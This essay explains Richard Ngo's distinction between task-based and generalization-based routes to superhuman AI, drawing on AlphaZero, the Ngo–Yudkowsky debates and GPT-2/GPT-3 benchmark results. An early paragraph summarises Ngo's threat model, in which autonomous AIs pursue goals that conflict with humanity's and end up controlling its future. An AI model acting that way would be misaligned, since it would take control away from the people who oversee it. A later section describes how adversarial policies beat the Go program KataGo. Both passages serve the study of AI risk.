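# Generalization-based and task-based routes to superhuman general AI

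## What are the task-based and generalization-based routes?

Present-day AI systems learn most of their abilities from examples or practice. Such a system can come to do well at many tasks in two broad ways. Its developers can train it for each task separately, or they can train it broadly and rely on it to apply what it has learned to tasks with which it has little or no experience. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, called these the task-based and generalization-based approaches in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He expected general intelligence to come from the generalization-based approach.

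Ngo wrote the report to make the best available case that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. The case has four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with ours; and the AIs will end up controlling humanity's future. Ngo claims there is a significant chance of this outcome unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. The distinction between the two routes belongs to the first step, which concerns AIs' capabilities rather than their goals.

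By intelligence Ngo means the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, a definition that comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter originally wrote of "environments" rather than tasks. Ngo explained in a comment on *AGI safety from first principles* that each of their environments already includes a reward function, a rule for scoring what the agent does, which makes it a task. He also granted that this defines intelligence by results, and that a definition in terms of mental processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful. Under the results-based definition, a system that practiced a thousand tasks one by one would get the same score as a system that generalized to them, so the definition cannot by itself favor either approach.

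Ngo's other two definitions differ on whether they require generalization. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that generalizes well enough to reach human level on a wide range of tasks, including tasks with little data. AGI must therefore generalize by definition. Superintelligence is AI that does better than all of humanity could if it coordinated globally without other advanced AI. This definition mentions only performance and leaves open how a system acquired its abilities.

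### The two approaches

The task-based approach means building AI that does well at many tasks because developers specifically optimized it for each one. Ngo compares it to the use of electricity, a powerful and very general technology that engineers still have to work out how to apply to each use. A design for a lamp, for example, doesn't help much in designing a telephone. An AI industry on this model would collect data and run training separately for translation, reading X-rays, driving, and possibly a very large number of other tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that AI services of this kind could reach superhuman performance across complex work.

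The generalization-based approach means building AI that can do new tasks with little or no training on them, by drawing on its experience of other tasks. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a reader's summary of Ngo's report, contrasts an AI that becomes good at chess by training only on chess, which is the task-based approach, with one that trains on a wide variety of other puzzles and games and then learns chess once people put it to use, which is generalization. Ngo's main model for generalization is humans, who cope with modern life even though their minds evolved in very different conditions. Ngo also pointed to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, as early signs that machines could do something similar. Running a company is Ngo's example of a task where practice data would be too scarce for any other approach.

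### How the training works

Both approaches today mostly use neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little so that the results improve.

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training. For a language model, it usually means predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and training adjusts the weights so that "Paris" gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. A hospital might train a pretrained model on a few thousand referral letters, each marked with the right department, until it can sort new letters. In few-shot learning, the user puts a handful of examples into the prompt,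 and the weights don't change. For instance, the prompt might give three English words with their Welsh equivalents and then a fourth English word, and the model supplies the missing Welsh.

In reinforcement learning the system learns by trial and error: it acts, it receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is a small and clean example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*, started it from random weights and gave it no knowledge of a game except the rules. The network takes in a board position and puts out two things, a list of probabilities **p** for the possible moves and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search procedure then plays out many continuations, with the network as its guide, and arrives at a second list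 of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because the search has looked ahead. AlphaZero chooses moves for both players in this way until the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared term falls as the estimated result gets closer to the real one. The logarithmic term falls as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search. The term with the constant *c* discourages large weights. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which yields better training examples, and the cycle repeats. The process uses no human games.

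Transfer is improvement at one task caused by training on a different one. AlphaZero shows no transfer. Its method was general, since Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but they trained a separate instance for each game. Plaat (2026) also notes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that training starts from scratch for each game, and lists the transfer of concepts from one game to another as an open question.

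Transfer between board games is possible on a small scale. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) trained AlphaZero-style networks on one game, then moved the weights to another game or to a variant of the same one. In several cases the network played the new game well without further training, especially when it moved from a smaller game to a larger one. In many others the earlier training helped after some fine-tuning, even where the games differed by more than the size or shape of the board. In some cases the earlier training clearly hurt performance, even after fine-tuning. The effect of transfer therefore has to be measured for each pair of tasks.

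### Why the distinction is a matter of degree

Whether a system has generalized to a new task depends on what counts as a new task. Rohin Shah, who summarized Ngo's argument for the Alignment Newsletter, wrote in a comment on *AGI safety from first principles* that task-based and generalization-based systems lie on a spectrum, because a system's type depends on how one defines the space of tasks.

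Ngo's own illustration is AlphaZero, which trained by playing against itself and then, in Ngo's telling, played against humans. Are those one task or two? If playing chess is a single task, AlphaZero simply did what it had practiced. But a human opponent has a different style and different plans from AlphaZero's own, and one could as well say that it learned to beat one sort of opponent and generalized to another. (The tests that Silver and colleagues published were in fact against other programs. AlphaZero lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. This makes no difference to the puzzle, since AlphaZero had not trained against Stockfish either.)

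Later work on Go gives some reason to think that the step from self-play to other opponents matters. KataGo is a Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, and it is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet it plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It defeats KataGo by steering the game until KataGo has a large ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo does not detect the danger to the group until it is lost. Human experts have learned this method and can use it to beat KataGo without computer help.

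KataGo's developer tried to train the weakness away. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers then trained new opponents against the improved versions. One of them won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from that attack to KataGo's training, but the researchers produced another ring-building opponent that beat the May 2024 version.

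Beating a clumsy ring-builder and beating a champion were evidently different tasks for KataGo, although they are the same task under the rules of Go. How different two tasks are therefore depends on what the system has learned as well as on how the tasks look to people. But this result is easy to overstate, because a system can generalize well to the opponents it is likely to meet and still lose to one built to defeat it. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, and they used up to 14 percent as much compute as its training had taken to search for a weakness.

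### How much practice is allowed?

"Little or no training" is also a matter of degree. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked Ngo how much practice a system may have at a new task and still count as generalizing. Ngo answered weeks or months of experience, whereas AI systems for the strategy game StarCraft trained on centuries of play.

The allowance is generous, but two centuries is still 1,200 times as long as two months. Two months is also roughly what people allow each other, since a competent adult in an unfamiliar job usually needs weeks or months to become useful. On this reading, a system would be a counterexample to Ngo's view only if it needed practice on the StarCraft scale, rather than some fine-tuning, before it could do a new job.

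Learning speed has to be measured by experience rather than elapsed time. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games in parallel, and the network went through 300,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each in that time. That is about 1.2 billion positions, far more than a human player could see in a lifetime.

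### Three meanings of generality

Even Ngo uses "general" in more than one sense, and he distinguished three in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 conversation with the podcast host Daniel Filan. The first is the ability to deal with a wide range of environments. The second is efficient learning, such as picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations. The third is acting coherently over long periods, so that a system can carry out a task that takes days, weeks or months.

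At least in theory, a system can have either range or the ability to learn quickly without the other. A company could train one system on a thousand office tasks with abundant data for each, and the system would have range without being a quick learner. A language model might learn the format of a table from two examples but lose track of a project that lasts a week.

Ngo thinks that the three are still connected. In a narrow domain, a system can rely on memorized rules of thumb or store all the information it needs in its weights. Memory is not enough when environments are very varied, when data are scarce or when the task is long, so the system needs something that can "get more out of less." This is plausible for scarce data, which nearly amounts to that need by definition, but it is less obvious for range. A developer with enough data for every environment can widen the range without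 requiring the system to learn more from less, as the task-based approach proposes. So evidence that AI has become more general in range does not yet show that it has become a more efficient learner.

Ngo told Filan that generality comes in degrees. Ngo thought AIs would most likely beat humans at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, then an hour, then perhaps a day, before they could handle work that takes six months or a year, such as long-term research or starting a company. Ngo guessed that each tenfold increase in length would be about as hard as the one before, and also expected systems to need less and less data in new domains. On this view, AI would advance by steps along two of the three scales rather than become general on a single day.

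### Breadth and transfer

A model is broad if it can do many tasks. Transfer occurs when training on some tasks makes a system better at others. The case that matters most to Ngo's argument is transfer to tasks the system never trained on. A broad model may owe its breadth to transfer, or its developers may have trained it on every task it can do.

If developers train one network on chess, shogi and Go together and it plays all three well, the network has breadth. To find out whether there was any transfer, they would need to compare it with a second network of the same design, trained on the same number of chess games and nothing else. If the first network plays better chess, then training on shogi or Go has helped. They could also train both networks on a fourth game and see which learns it from fewer examples. The board-game networks that moved from a small game to a larger one show transfer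 with hardly any breadth.

Language models make the comparison much harder. Their pretraining text is so large and varied that it may contain thousands of worked solutions to problems similar to one the tester considers new. Developers also fine-tune their models on many kinds of work and rarely publish a full list. High scores on forty different examinations show that a model has broad abilities, but those scores could result from transfer or from separate practice for each examination. Evidence for transfer has to come from studies that vary the training while keeping the test fixed, or from tasks that could not have been in the training.

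## Why might training on each task fail to produce general ability?

Ngo's case against the task-based approach is mainly about data. To train an AI for a task, developers need many examples of the task or many chances for the AI to practice it, and Ngo thinks that some of the most important jobs offer neither. The argument in *AGI safety from first principles* has roughly these steps:

1. Some important jobs, such as running a large company, depend on a very wide range of information about the organization and the world around it.
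2. Developers cannot simulate all this well enough to generate practice data.
3. Real examples of people doing these jobs are very few by the standards of reinforcement learning.
4. So it is impractical to train AI directly to do these jobs well.
5. AI can instead learn useful skills, such as planning and fast learning, from other tasks that have plenty of data, and then adapt to these jobs with little further training.
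6. So the first AI to do these jobs well will be AI that generalizes.

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical claims, and steps 4 and 6 are inferences from them. The conclusion is about which approach succeeds first. Ngo allows that an enormous research effort helped by other task-based AIs might produce a superhuman chief executive through direct training, but he expects AIs that generalize to arrive sooner. The conclusion would be false if someone trained a superhuman chief executive on company data alone while general systems still failed at the job.

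The shortage of data does not by itself show that generalization works. If step 4 is true but step 5 is false, neither approach could produce an AI that runs a company well. Ngo therefore needs separate support for step 5, and he draws much of it from human evolution.

### The chief executive example

A chief executive sets a company's direction, chooses whom to hire and gives speeches. Ngo points out that the right choices depend on the company's industry, size, location and culture, its relations with competitors and governments, and how all of these will change over decades. He thinks much the same is true of entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who reshape their fields.

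As a rough estimate, suppose that 50,000 companies are large enough to learn from, that usable records go back 40 years, and that the average chief executive stays for eight years. That makes 250,000 careers. If each chief executive makes one major decision a month, the records hold 24 million decisions. AlphaZero's network trained on about 1.2 billion positions, fifty times as many, before it overtook Stockfish at chess, a single board game with fixed rules.

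Better algorithms might make up for a factor of fifty, but the decisions are much poorer training data than the chess positions. The minutes of a board meeting leave out most of what the chief executive knew, whereas a chess position contains nearly everything that matters to the next move. The result of a decision is also less clear than the result of a chess game, because a company's profits five years after a merger depend partly on interest rates, rivals and luck.

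Companies also differ in many ways. Even if only twenty yes-or-no facts about a company mattered to a decision, there would be about a million kinds of company, four times the number of careers in the records, so most kinds would have no example. Even a system trained only on chief executives would have to generalize from some companies to others.

Learning by practice would be slower still. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so it could make a bad move and see what followed. At a hundred positions per game, 1.2 billion positions equal about 12 million games. An AI that practiced in real companies, for eight years at a time, would need 96 million years of company time to match that number of games. If all 50,000 companies took part at once, the practice would take more than 1,900 years.

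### Where the data argument could fail

The claim about broad context would be wrong if good decisions depended on only a few facts. For example, if a formula using ten standard financial figures chose strategies as well as experienced executives do, learning the job would take far less data than it seems to. Developers might also split the job into smaller tasks with more data for each, which is the rival view's answer to Ngo.

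In 2021, Ngo debated the future of AI in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI might destroy humanity. One question was whether developers could simulate such jobs. Ngo expected it to be hard to build artificial environments rich enough to train agents for long-term goals. Yudkowsky replied that posing a hard problem generally takes less effort than solving it, so the environments would hold up progress much less than the AIs themselves.

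Yudkowsky's point is convincing for puzzles and games, but a simulated company has to be accurate as well as difficult. Its customers and competitors must react as real ones would, or the AI will learn to succeed in an unrealistic market. Such an AI might still learn general planning skills, which would support step 5 but not refute step 2. To refute step 2, someone would have to build a simulator that could forecast how different decisions would turn out in real companies outside its data.

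Another idea is to have AI generate the missing data. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether narrow AI systems could invent nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). Ngo suggested that if there were too few simulations, people could train another narrow system to help produce more. Yudkowsky replied that if there are too few samples to train an AI for the task, there are also too few to train an AI that generates more of them. This seems right where both systems would have to learn the same facts from the same records. A shortage of samples matters less where people already know the rules, as they do in chess, because a program can then generate correct examples without learning anything. People don't know the rules of business well enough to write such a program.

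The number of examples an AI needs depends on how efficiently it learns. When Ngo was writing, reinforcement learning often took billions of steps, even for tasks much simpler than running a company. An algorithm would refute step 3 if it started from random weights and learned a comparably broad job from a few hundred thousand cases. If a pretrained model did this, step 3 could still be true, because the model would be drawing on its earlier experience, as Ngo expects AI to do. Adding biographies, business news and the records of junior managers to the training data raises the same problem, since it is harder to call the training direct as the data become more varied.

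### What Ngo concedes to direct training

Ngo expects direct training to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful. In 2020 he was confident it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before generalization did. He also thought it might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. But general-purpose models have since become the strongest in mathematics.

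Ngo went further in September 2021, in a document that Yudkowsky annotated. AIs had succeeded at chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and DOTA, and predicting how proteins fold, with much less generality than people had expected. Ngo thought this would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky commented that he could easily imagine an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI became powerful enough to destroy the world, but he was much more doubtful about one that designed nanotechnology.

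If Ngo's concessions are right, AI could do much of the world's skilled work before it became generally intelligent, and the data argument would apply only to jobs that need unusually broad context and have few training examples. Those may still be among the most influential jobs.

### The argument from human evolution

Ngo supports step 5 by arguing that humans already do something like it. Natural selection gave our ancestors sharp senses, social skills and the capacity to learn quickly, and each child then learns language and a detailed knowledge of society. Almost none of this learning happens on the tasks adults do for a living. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Companies with tradable shares have existed for only about 400 years, or 16 generations, so natural selection has had hardly any time to adapt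 people to running them. Ngo thinks people can run them because their skills were general to begin with. For example, abstraction lets people see what different situations have in common, so they don't have to learn about each one separately.

Yudkowsky had used similar evidence years earlier against the economist Robin Hanson, who by Yudkowsky's account expected AI to need training in many separate domains. Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to that debate in the first of the 2021 conversations. Yudkowsky argued that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can still design cars. He also compared related abilities to driving a red car and driving a blue one, since a system that learns to drive red cars will be very close to driving blue cars, whether or not its developers wanted that.

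Even chief executives with decades of experience have had far less practice than AlphaZero. Many take the job after thirty years of work, often in similar but more junior roles, which is about 60,000 hours if they worked full-time. At one decision a minute, that is 3.6 million decisions, and AlphaZero trained on over 300 times as many game positions. People clearly learn more from each example than AlphaZero did, most likely because of their earlier experience.

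A more serious worry is that running a company may resemble what our ancestors did. They formed alliances, judged one another's characters and competed for status and resources, as chief executives do. Ngo himself told Filan that humans have a strong advantage at gathering resources and expanding into new areas, but are much less specialized for mathematical research. If so, running a company is a weaker example of generalizing to a distant task than Ngo's argument suggests, and mathematics is a better one.

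The human case is also a single example, so it proves that general intelligence can arise from training on other tasks but gives little evidence of how often this happens. *Limits to Learning*, an essay drawing on anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on culture, notes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and nonhuman primates all reached roughly the same level of intelligence on separate branches of the tree of life, and that only humans went far beyond it. This suggests that a varied and demanding environment isn't enough to produce general intelligence, and that something else about our ancestors made the difference.

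Nobody is sure which feature of our evolution or brains let humans generalize so well. Ngo mentions the hypothesis that an arms race in social intelligence was necessary before people could pass on culture on a large scale. He argues that developers could recreate this feature, and most other candidates, in artificial environments and neural networks. Quantum effects in neurons would be very hard to copy, but he thinks conditions in the brain are too messy for intelligence to depend on them. This is a good reply to the claim that machines can never generalize as humans do, but developers would still have to find out which feature to copy.

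Ngo raised another possible reason, which he called the genomic bottleneck, in the first conversation with Yudkowsky. Parents can't pass on what they know through their genes, so each child has to learn about the world afresh. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genome couldn't store the strength of each connection even if evolution favored it. Ngo argued that people would be much worse at new tasks if the bottleneck were looser, and Yudkowsky agreed. Neural networks have nothing quite like it, because developers can copy a trained network's weights exactly. If the bottleneck is a large part of why humans generalize, then ordinary training could produce AI that knows far more than any person but adapts less well.

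Step 5 would be hard to defend if AIs trained on a larger and more varied set of tasks got no better at tasks outside their training, or improved at a new task only when developers added very similar examples. Recent trials in which AI runs a small business are a more direct test.

### Does memorizing patterns lead to understanding?

Step 5 also depends on what AI learns from that data. In the first conversation, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a vast number of "memorized shallow patterns". He suspected that adding more layers to the same sort of network would not be enough to produce AGI.

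Ngo replied in the September document that pattern memorization and general intelligence lie on a spectrum. To memorize more and more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, this gradually gives it a model of the world.

A system with enough memory could, for example, add three-digit numbers by storing the answers for all 810,000 possible pairs. There are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers. Long before that point, learning the sums of single digits and how to carry takes less memory than storing every answer, and it also lets the system add numbers it has never seen.

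Yudkowsky agreed that memorizing more patterns requires deeper understanding, but replied that this did not show that networks like GPT-3 could eventually generalize as deeply as humans do, and from as few examples. Earlier kinds of network had struggled with deeper patterns, and GPT-3's design might too. So the disagreement was about whether the existing method would reach that level without major new ideas. Ngo admitted that his position was partly hindsight, since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models came out. Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3 as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and said Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of its success.

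They did agree that a system can be tested on examples slightly outside its data, where it should fail if it has learned only shallow patterns. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 by 18 meters. But he conceded that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had already shown the two problems to be close together.

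Ngo and Yudkowsky found it much harder to agree on how GPT-3 compared with people. Ngo asked how much training a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence would need to answer questions about economics as well as GPT-3, and suggested a month with a textbook. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He said that in a fairer version, the person would read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit, write new ones, and be told whether they sounded real. He thought GPT-3 had an advantage in breadth but lacked the depth of even a 10th-percentile human.

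Ngo then asked about a future model that could hold its own in debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new. He said that a model could debate this well using points it had found on the internet, without being able to do science. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write correct scientific papers, and mostly thought the same of GPT-5 if it was only a larger GPT-3. He couldn't entirely rule out a system that did science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

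That last possibility makes the word "shallow" hard to apply. When an AI makes a discovery, people can disagree about whether it learned to think deeply or the discovery didn't need deep thought. For example, Ngo predicted that shallow methods, with some new techniques, would work for mathematics as they had for Go, and Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science. The proofs that AI has since produced are therefore compatible with both views. How well a system does just outside its training data is a better measure, because people can check it without first agreeing on what counts as depth.

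Ngo later told Filan that AGI will definitely need real reasoning, but that he didn't see a fundamental difference between reasoning and pattern recognition. Scientists think in metaphors and mathematicians picture numbers as objects, and he saw both as matching patterns across domains. If he is right, a network might learn to reason without being specially designed to. The examples make this plausible, but they don't show that existing networks will learn the patterns that matter.

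### What separates humans from chimpanzees?

As Ngo understood them, Yudkowsky's doubts about gradual progress had a parallel in evolution. Humans do science and chimpanzees don't, which might mean that our ancestors' thinking changed sharply. AI might need a similar change before it could reason reliably about unfamiliar subjects.

Ngo thought this unlikely, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and there was little time for a new way of thinking to evolve. He instead proposed three differences: humans have bigger brains, they grow up in a rich culture, and they have many small adaptations in motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in speech and mimicry, that help them learn from others. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) similarly lists language, a strong tendency to learn socially, and cooperation within groups.

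On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but it isn't aimed at learning economically valuable skills. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo did not expect later systems to get a sudden gain from it as humans did. Yudkowsky replied that humans had crossed a threshold in culture or communication, and that AI would probably cross strange thresholds of its own. He also noted that developers can keep adding computing power to an AI, whereas brains can't grow or join together like that. But he declined to give his own account of what AGI requires, saying that a correct one would help people build it, so readers have no detailed alternative to compare with Ngo's.

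*Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers two possible reasons why other species lack even a simple culture. Evolution may have happened to miss it, or a simple culture may be of little use to animals far below human ability. If evolution missed it, many species should be able to benefit from a little more culture without bigger brains or better social skills. If no species could, the jump in culture's usefulness is probably a more general fact about minds, and AI might go through a similar jump. *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that AI systems will at some point make such a jump and start to work very well in domains far from their training, as humans do and chimpanzees don't.

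Based on his account, Ngo predicted that chimpanzees could do a range of jobs, mostly manual labor, if they had human adaptations for cultural learning and cooperation and were raised in a human culture. He found the results from Washoe, a chimpanzee raised in a human family, moderately impressive but very uncertain. He also imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to surviving in the wild. He claimed that this species would be superhuman at scientific research, even in new areas. Yudkowsky found this hard to picture.

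The imaginary species complicates Ngo's 2020 argument. If so little general intelligence is enough for superhuman science, thorough training on scientific work might produce it without humanlike generalization. This fits the concessions he made in the same document and brings his position closer to the task-based approach than his original argument suggests.

Ngo's last prediction concerned an AI that had been trained only to answer questions and had reached human level at that task. He expected that getting it to match humans at a range of real-world tasks, without specific training, would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than like teaching an adult a new subject. So he didn't think every data-rich task would work for step 5. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who commented on the document, doubted the comparison. She suggested that predicting the world and acting in it may have much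 more in common than surviving as a chimpanzee and doing science. If Barnes is right, a model trained mostly to predict text might need fairly little extra training to act on what it has learned.

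## What did GPT-2 and GPT-3 show about generalization?

Ngo's main examples of generalization in machines were GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020 he wrote that GPT-2 was first trained to predict the next word and then set records on many other language tasks without training specific to them. If he was right, the models supported step 5 of his argument, that AI can learn useful skills from tasks with plenty of data and apply them to other tasks. The original papers only partly support his account.

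### One dataset for each task

Before 2019, the usual way to build a language system was to collect a dataset for a single task. To detect complaints in customer emails, for example, developers would gather several thousand emails, pay people to label them, train a system on most of them and test it on the rest. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), called such systems "narrow experts". These systems often failed when the input changed slightly, and Radford and colleagues suspected that training on one task and one kind of text was a major reason.

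By 2018, most developers of the best systems pretrained one network, such as Google's BERT, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. This was already partly a generalization-based approach, because the pretraining helped with every task. But each task still needed its own dataset, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They also warned that a large model fine-tuned on narrow data can pick up accidental cues, so a human-level test score may exaggerate how well the model does the real task.

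Another option was to train one model on many datasets at once. The two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and training objective. Radford and colleagues pointed out that each pair counts as only one example when the aim is to handle new tasks. Machine learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize well, so developers might need as many datasets. This closely resembles Ngo's data argument, but it concerns the supply of tasks rather than the supply of examples for one task.

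### GPT-2's records and its weaker results

Radford and colleagues hoped that ordinary web pages would supply the missing tasks. One page in their training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and says it is better in French, as "parfum". A model has to translate to predict that French word. Other pages contain questions with answers, or long articles with summaries.

The idea can be put in terms of probabilities. Multiplying a language model's predictions for the successive pieces of a text x, s₁ to sₙ, gives the probability of the whole text:

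p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A system for one task learns p(output | input), but a general system has to learn p(output | input, task), because the same sentence might need to be translated or summarized. People can describe the task in words, so the task, input and output can all be written as one text. A model that predicts text well enough can then do the task by predicting the output.

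GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, over ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three "karma" points from other users. This gave about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Radford and colleagues then tested the model on standard datasets without fine-tuning it.

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modeling datasets. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes many newspaper articles, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 46.5 to 35.8. It did much worse than earlier systems on the One Billion Word Benchmark, probably in part because that dataset shuffles its sentences, which removes the longer context.

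These records were all for predicting words, which GPT-2 was trained to do, so they show that it could generalize to new kinds of text, but not that it could do new tasks. Its other record comes closer to what Ngo described. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, which usually takes common sense. GPT-2 got 70.7 percent right, seven points above the previous best, though the test has only 273 questions and guessing would get about half right.

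GPT-2 was far from the record on the other tasks. The reading, summarization and translation scores below measure, on scales from 0 to 100, how closely its output matched human-written text.

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | Nearly 89 for a fine-tuned system based on BERT |
| Summarizing news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article; 32.8 for the best system |
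| Translating English into French | 5 | Slightly higher for replacing each word using a bilingual word list |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that could search documents |

So Ngo's statement was too generous. Radford and colleagues were more cautious and wrote that GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning was "still far from use-able" in practice.

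Yet some of GPT-2's weak results are better evidence of generalization than its record-setting ones. OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than similar translation research normally used. GPT-2 still translated French into English better than several earlier systems that had trained without paired translations. To get summaries, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after each article. Without this hint, the score fell by 6.4 points, so a few characters were enough to change which task the model did. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without the 127,000 training examples they had needed. But some of its answers came from simple shortcuts, such as replying to a "who" question with any name in the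 passage.

### How GPT-3 was different

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, the short pieces a model divides text into. They also trained seven smaller versions for comparison, the smallest with 125 million weights.

They tested GPT-3 in three ways. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only a description of the task. In one-shot testing it also contains one solved example, and in few-shot testing it contains as many as will fit, usually 10 to 100. One of the tasks was to restore words whose letters had been moved from one end to the other. A short few-shot prompt for it could look like this:

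> Put the letters back in order to make a word.
> enwood = wooden
> etmark = market
> rylibra = library
> incapta =

The model should continue with "captain". With only the "wooden" example, the test would be one-shot, and with no examples it would be zero-shot. On the real version of this task, GPT-3 solved 3.7 percent of the problems with no examples, 21.7 percent with one and 37.9 percent with 100.

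### GPT-3 against fine-tuned systems

GPT-3 beat fine-tuned systems on some tests and did no better than chance on others.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answers to trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% | Near 0 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% | Near 0 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language-understanding tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 | Varies by task |
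| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% | 50% |
| ANLI, round 3 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 40.2% | 48.3% | 33% |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive because the earlier record belonged to a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents, whereas GPT-3 answered from its weights alone. Even with no examples, it got 64.3 percent, compared with 60.5 for the best fine-tuned system without access to documents. But GPT-3 scored below the best fine-tuned systems on two similar tests, with 29.9 percent against 44.5 on Natural Questions and 41.5 against 45.5 on WebQuestions.

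On LAMBADA, the examples helped mostly by making the task clear. Nothing in a passage indicates that the next word must end it, so a language model often predicts a word that would fit in the middle of a longer sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions, and several examples in this format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2 to 86.4 percent. A single example lowered it to 72.5 percent, perhaps because one was too few to show the pattern.

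On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned BERT, which got 69.0. BERT had used 125,000 labeled examples and GPT-3 only 32 for each of eight tasks, or 256 in total, but GPT-3 had about 500 times as many weights. A fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, held the record of 89.0. In 2020, fine-tuning on each task was still the better way to get a high score on SuperGLUE if one had the data.

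GPT-3 did poorly on WiC and ANLI, two tests that involve comparing two pieces of text. On WiC it did no better than chance, although Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the question. It did almost as badly on ANLI, scoring only 36.8 percent in the first round against a record of 73.8, though in the third round it closed almost half the gap between chance and the record. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might be weak at such comparisons because it processes text only from left to right, whereas BERT uses the text on both sides of each word.

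### Arithmetic

Brown and colleagues also tested arithmetic, where storing every answer soon becomes impractical. GPT-3 had to write the exact answer, so a random guess would almost never be right. With 50 examples in the prompt, its accuracy was:

| Number of digits | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 98.9% |
| Three | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Four | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Five | 9–10% | 9–10% |

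GPT-3 also got 29.2 percent of two-digit multiplications right. The next smaller version, with 13 billion weights, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10 percent of the other arithmetic problems.

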